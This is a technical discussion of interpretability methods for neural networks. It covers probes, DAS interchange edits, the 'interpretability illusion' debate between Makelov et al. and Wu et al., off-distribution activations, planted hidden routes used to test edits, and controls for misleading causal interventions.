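In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one failed edit to a poor direction, and correcting the direction reversed their conclusion. They asked whether models trained on both images and text use image-related directions to solve spatial problems given only in words. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for text and for images, removed it, and compared how much this harmed performance on navigation problems and on logical expressions.

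In Chameleon-30B, removing the direction had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths when the researchers estimated it from the model's table of token vectors or from sequences of artificial image tokens. They then re-estimated it from real images, which they passed through the model's own image encoder together with text. The new direction was roughly 55–65° from the one based on artificial tokens. Removing it from the middle layers reduced accuracy on navigation from 57.6% to 24.0%, while accuracy on logical expressions stayed at about 55%. The earlier lack of a selective effect was therefore due to how the direction had been estimated.

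The results for BAGEL, a model that both understands and generates images, are harder to interpret. A probe along the direction from its image-understanding pathway could tell navigation problems from logical expressions with 73% accuracy. Removing half of the activation's component along that direction didn't harm navigation more than logic. Removing larger sets of directions from the same pathway did more damage, but it harmed logic at least as much as navigation. The model may not use this information for spatial problems, or may store it together with information that every task needs.

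The 73% is weak evidence of a spatial encoding because the two kinds of problem use different words. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions separated them with 82.5% accuracy on average. The image-related direction separated them with only 54% accuracy, yet removing it at one layer lowered accuracy by 76 points on a task about the positions of coloured objects and did not lower it on a logic task. Choosing directions by how well they separate the two kinds of problem would have ruled this one out.

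Choosing a better direction can't fix every failed edit. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang replaced whole activations in their counting network, so they didn't have to choose a direction. Their edits at the objects' positions still failed in the final layers.

The mismatch was different at the position the network uses for its final answer. Probes could read the count there with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the activation changed the answer only when done in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to this position in the middle layers, so it can overwrite the replacement. In such cases, the edit fails because of where the experimenter makes it, which may also have happened in the one-layer Othello networks.

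If copying the whole activation from another input changes the output but an edit along the probe's direction doesn't, the first thing to check is the probe. The experimenter can measure the variance of the activations along its direction, refit it with a range of penalties, and try the difference in means or the covariance with the target as the direction instead. If DAS also finds no effective direction at that layer and position, the null result is much better evidence that the network doesn't use the variable there.

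## Edits that change the output by a route the network does not normally use

Because DAS optimizes the effect of edits, it can find a direction that gives the right output through parts of the network that do nothing on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The 2024 conference version adds Atticus Geiger as an author. He led the work that introduced DAS and also co-wrote a reply that rejects the word "illusion".

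### A right answer through a silent unit

Makelov and colleagues explain the idea with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input $x$. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

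We now make an interchange edit along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. We run the network on $x = 1$ and take the new value from a run on $x = 3$. The activations $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$ have components $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the edit adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$. The result is $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as the unedited network gives for $x = 3$.

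Edits along the single units show where this effect comes from.

| Direction of the edit | Activation after the edit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(3, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(2, 1, 1)$ | 3 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | $(1, 0, 3)$ | 3 |

Editing either of the first two units alone does not change the output, but editing along a direction that combines them gives the right answer. The first unit differs between the two inputs, which makes the edit large. The second turns part of that edit into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

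If $v$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the disconnected direction, the edit moves the dormant unit by $\cos\theta \sin\theta$ times the natural difference along the disconnected direction. This factor is largest at 45°, so a search for the $v$ that optimizes the effect of edits will tend to mix the disconnected and dormant directions equally.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. The model had to complete texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that record whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to determine which name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part.

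With DAS, Makelov and colleagues learned one direction in the hidden units of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They made interchange edits between texts that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model answer "John". If $D$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{edited}}}{D}.$$

A score of 0 means no change, and at 100% the two names are equally likely.

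The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and a linear map turns their values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues split their MLP direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a connected part at right angles to it. They split their residual-stream direction into a part that the three main name-copying heads can read and a part that these heads cannot.

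| What the edit replaced | Score | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the part that the heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the part that they cannot read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

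Editing the MLP activation along the direction closes almost half the gap between the names, but replacing the whole activation slightly favours the right answer. In the residual stream, editing along the direction, editing along only the part of it that the heads read, and replacing the whole activation all have similar effects.

Makelov and colleagues also tested an MLP with random weights. They trained a DAS direction in its hidden units and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the gap even more than the original edit did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from its position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it.

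They expect this to be common. Suppose one layer writes a signal along a direction $r$ in the residual stream and a later layer reads it, with an MLP between the two layers.

1. The MLP's output map can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some direction in its hidden units produces $r$. This direction is dormant if the MLP doesn't normally contribute to the signal.
2. The MLP's input includes the signal, so its hidden units vary with it. Some of this variation falls in the disconnected dimensions.
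3. DAS can combine the two directions, as in the three-unit network.

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs of facts and a separate direction for each pair. Their edits could, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they deleted the disconnected part of the direction or replaced the whole MLP activation.

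This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edit with an edit along one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the score was below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the model gives the new fact a probability of 1.

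### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that deleting the disconnected part also makes good directions look bad. Take the third unit of the small network, $(0, 0, 1)$. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the split is

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2),$$

where the first part has no effect on the output. An edit along the second part has only 20% of the original effect, even though the third unit is the one that carries the input.

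The test is even less reliable here than Wu and colleagues say. The same calculation for the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves 40% of the effect, more than for the good direction. Part of the loss comes from using a short vector, since an edit's effect shrinks with the square of the vector's length. Wu and colleagues say the original code rescales each connected part to length 1, and they expect this to increase the loss, but it restores the full effect for both directions. The output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, so both connected parts point along it and the test can't distinguish them.

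GPT-2 has 768 connected dimensions, so the test can be more informative there. The whole-activation edit and the random weights also provide evidence against the MLP direction, and neither depends on this split.

Wu and colleagues also argue that 4.2% of answers flipped is too few to count as a discovery. When they reproduced the experiment, about 4% of answers flipped in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. About 85% was typical in their earlier work with DAS. They warn that a score based on logits can be large when little has changed. For example, the score is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

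In this experiment, the average gap before the edit was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, so that example doesn't apply. Closing 46.7% of the gap would leave odds of about 6 to 1, which is a real loss of confidence. Makelov and colleagues add that several components carry the signal, so we shouldn't expect one alone to flip the answer. Still, anyone who required a high flip rate would have rejected the MLP direction. A 100-dimensional version flipped only 13% of answers.

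The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS only had to find a way to produce one particular answer. The conference version itself suggests the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem, because its test used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

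The rest of the dispute is about what to call these directions. Wu and colleagues see them as facts about how the network represents information, and point out that there is no reason to expect natural variation to avoid the disconnected dimensions. We can also rotate the coordinates of the three-unit network so that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes the unit that carries the input, leaving one disconnected unit and one silent unit. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but answer that heads and MLPs do different jobs in real models, so an explanation that mixes their activations is less convincing.

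Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP direction can influence the answer, which no one disputes. The claim that the layer 8 MLP normally transmits the order of the names is much weaker, because a random MLP in the same place gives the same result. The reply doesn't discuss the random MLP experiment.

### Distance from ordinary activations

The edited activation $(2, 1, 1)$ is off-distribution, because the second unit is 0 on every input. But the good edit along the third unit gives $(1, 0, 3)$, which is off-distribution too, because the first and third units always match on real inputs.

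*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to avoid producing activations unlike the natural ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, we get $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin. The same happens for nearly any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured edited activations from mean-difference edits, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS, which are all common methods. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than a natural baseline.

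An edit can cause activations to depart from those the network normally produces. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a route the network doesn't normally use or changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't measure. Which departures matter depends on the claim. An experimenter who only wants to control the output may not care if the edit uses an abnormal route, but that would undermine a claim about how the network normally works.

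In the three-unit network, rejecting edits that move an activation too far from natural ones would reject the good edit before the misleading one. The good edit produces $(1, 0, 3)$, which is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the nearest natural activation, while the misleading edit produces $(2, 1, 1)$, which is only $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ away.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. They planted hidden routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each route is a new unit in a later MLP that computes

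$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot z - b),$$

where $z$ is the MLP's input, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays at 0 until an edit pushes the activation further along $u$ than any prompt does. Liu and Chen could switch the units off and see which successful edits then failed.

One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". On this task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted route, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because these successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can trigger a planted route, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

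They had more success with a check on later layers. They recorded the range of each later MLP unit on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then repeated the edit with every unit held within its range. In the three-unit network, this would hold the second unit at 0, so the output from $(2, 1, 1)$ would fall back to 1, while the output from $(1, 0, 3)$ would stay at 3. In the language models, the check identified the planted routes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 whenever those routes pushed single units out of range.

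It failed on routes made of unusual combinations of ordinary values, where its AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations closer to similar natural ones beforehand helped in some models but not all.

### Directions fitted by decoding

A probe is less likely than DAS to find a dormant direction, because it is trained only on ordinary activations. In the three-unit network, the second unit never varies, so it has no covariance with $x$. The difference in means between high and low inputs points along $(1, 0, 1)$, and ridge regression gives the same direction. Interchanging along it from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$ gives $(3, 0, 3)$, the network's normal activation for $x = 3$. A probe that reads only the first unit decodes $x$ perfectly, but an edit along its direction doesn't change the output. So a direction fitted by decoding is more likely to fail when the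 network uses the variable than to succeed by an unusual route.

This protection is weaker when an experimenter adds a large multiple of the direction instead of exchanging natural values. Least squares without a penalty is the riskiest choice because it can give large weights to directions along which the activations vary little.

To test how much optimization matters, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained easily visible planted routes. On the he-or-she task, 80–100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on those routes. On the choice between "is" and "are", the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

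They also trained DAS before planting the routes, then applied its direction at up to four times the natural size. On the he-or-she task, between 31% and 77% of successes still depended mostly on the planted routes. DAS could not have selected for routes that did not yet exist, so making an edit too large can be enough to cause the problem.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found far less reliance on out-of-range units. Except in Qwen2.5-7B, at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits and 0.8% of successful DAS edits relied heavily on later units being out of range. In Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred DAS from the direction of greatest variation and from the direction it had found before, 49 of its 154 successes on the is-or-are task relied on out-of-range units. When they barred it from the 32 main directions of variation instead of one, only 2 of 55 did. These cases are only candidates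 for routes the network does not normally use, because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. The low rates in the other models don't rule out such routes either, since the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted routes made from ordinary values.

It may be possible to change what DAS searches for by adding a penalty. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalized later MLP activations that looked unnatural. On the he-or-she task, this reduced the share of successes that depended on easily visible planted routes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the 32 main directions, the remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted routes, even with the penalty.

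### Maps that fit any algorithm

All these edits follow straight lines in activation space. Some researchers instead transform the activation with a nonlinear map, change one of the new coordinates and transform the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on these maps, almost any network can be made to fit any algorithm.

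The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can give every possible answer. Each activation then determines its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table, pairing any change in its coordinates with an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be capable of giving the answer.

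In experiments, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights. They also fitted the smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task. So a perfect score with such a map isn't evidence that the network runs the algorithm. The map needed for a perfect score did become simpler as training went on, so it might be informative to compare a trained network with a random one using maps of the same complexity.

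The theorem does not apply when the map is restricted to linear directions, but a researcher who can redefine the variable regains some of the freedom this restriction removes. Changing Othello labels from black and white to MINE and YOURS is a nonlinear step, since it multiplies a disc's colour by the player to move. This step is safe because one simple rule covers every square and game, and the rules of Othello determine the correct output after each edit. A relabelling with a separate exception for every awkward case would be much like a lookup table.

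### Removal and amnesic probing

Removing a direction tests whether the network relies on it. In the three-unit network, adding 1 to the second unit raises the output by 2, but removing that unit's value changes nothing because it is already 0. Editing along this direction can therefore change the output even though the network doesn't normally rely on it.

This test also fails on the mixed direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing it turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes $-x + x = 0$ for every input, which makes the network appear to depend completely on this direction. Removal has the same effect here as an interchange with the input 0, so it activates the silent unit in the same way.

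Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, removes a whole property instead of one direction. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier can recover the property. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations and measures how much worse it does its normal task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes the main conclusion as being that how well a probe can recover a property doesn't correlate with how much the task depends on it.

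Removing many directions from a network's activations can harm the network regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage from removing probe directions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. This control matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. On average, $k$ random directions hold a share $k/d$ of an activation's squared length, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Twenty random directions out of 768 hold about 2.6%. If the twenty probe directions hold 10%, removing them may do more damage because it deletes more of the activation. A stricter control would also match the share of squared length removed.

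Ravfogel, a co-author of amnesic probing, has since written on LessWrong that the classifier's direction is not generally the best one to remove. The logistic regression direction in the two-entry truth example illustrates this. Further rounds of removal delete more of the activation, some of which may be unrelated to the property. He notes that a later method, RLACE, removes just one direction and so disturbs the activations less.

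### Matching controls to errors

No single control covers every way an edit can mislead.

| Possible error | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The push is larger than any the network makes itself | Interchange edit with values from real inputs |
| Any push of this size would have a similar effect | Many random directions of equal size |
| The strength was a lucky choice | Fix the strength on separate data |
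| The edit changes far more than the variable | Measure outputs that should stay the same |
| The network doesn't rely on the direction | Removal |
| The effect goes through a normally silent route | Trace which later components read the direction, and hold them within their normal ranges |
| The search would succeed on any network | Repeat it on a network with random weights |

A single random direction is a weak control, because a learned direction that is no better than random still has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it. With 19 random directions, the chance of beating them all falls to 1 in 20. Random directions may also miss everything the network uses, so it helps to add differences between pairs of real activations as controls.

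Choosing the strength after seeing the results can make a useless edit look good. Suppose an edit has a 10% chance of passing the test at each of ten strengths, independently. It then has a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of passing at least once. This affects tests that sweep the strength separately for each case, as in some of the Othello edits. If the strength has to be tuned, it should be tuned the same way for the random directions.

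An edit can change the target output correctly and still damage others, so side effects need to be measured separately. For an Othello edit, that means reading the other 63 squares. For a truth edit, it could mean checking whether the model still answers questions unrelated to truth. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Canby and colleagues among studies that question how effective, faithful and selective such interventions are.

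Makelov and colleagues traced how the network uses the residual-stream direction they found with DAS. Without using DAS, they calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. An edit along the calculated direction scored 111.5%. They also confirmed that the heads known to record the order of the names write along the DAS direction. Identifying both the heads that write this information and the heads that read it makes it much harder to explain the edit's effect by a silent route.

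Jung and colleagues used several of these controls on a direction from a probe that predicted whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They added this direction to the activations of the language model OLMo as it wrote stories, and compared the direction with one random orthogonal direction of the same length. They also checked the quality of the stories.

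At the two highest strengths, pushing forwards made such events more common and pushing backwards made them less common, with some loss of quality. But those strengths were 16 and 32 times the standard deviation of ordinary activations along the direction. The experiment is therefore evidence that the direction can steer OLMo, but it provides little evidence about whether OLMo uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

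The choice of model also makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Jung and colleagues picked OLMo after a pilot in which the same kind of edit failed in Gemma, which had the most accurate probes of the four models they tested. The main experiment also reused 30 of its 100 random seeds from the pilot, so a repeat with entirely new seeds would be a fairer test.
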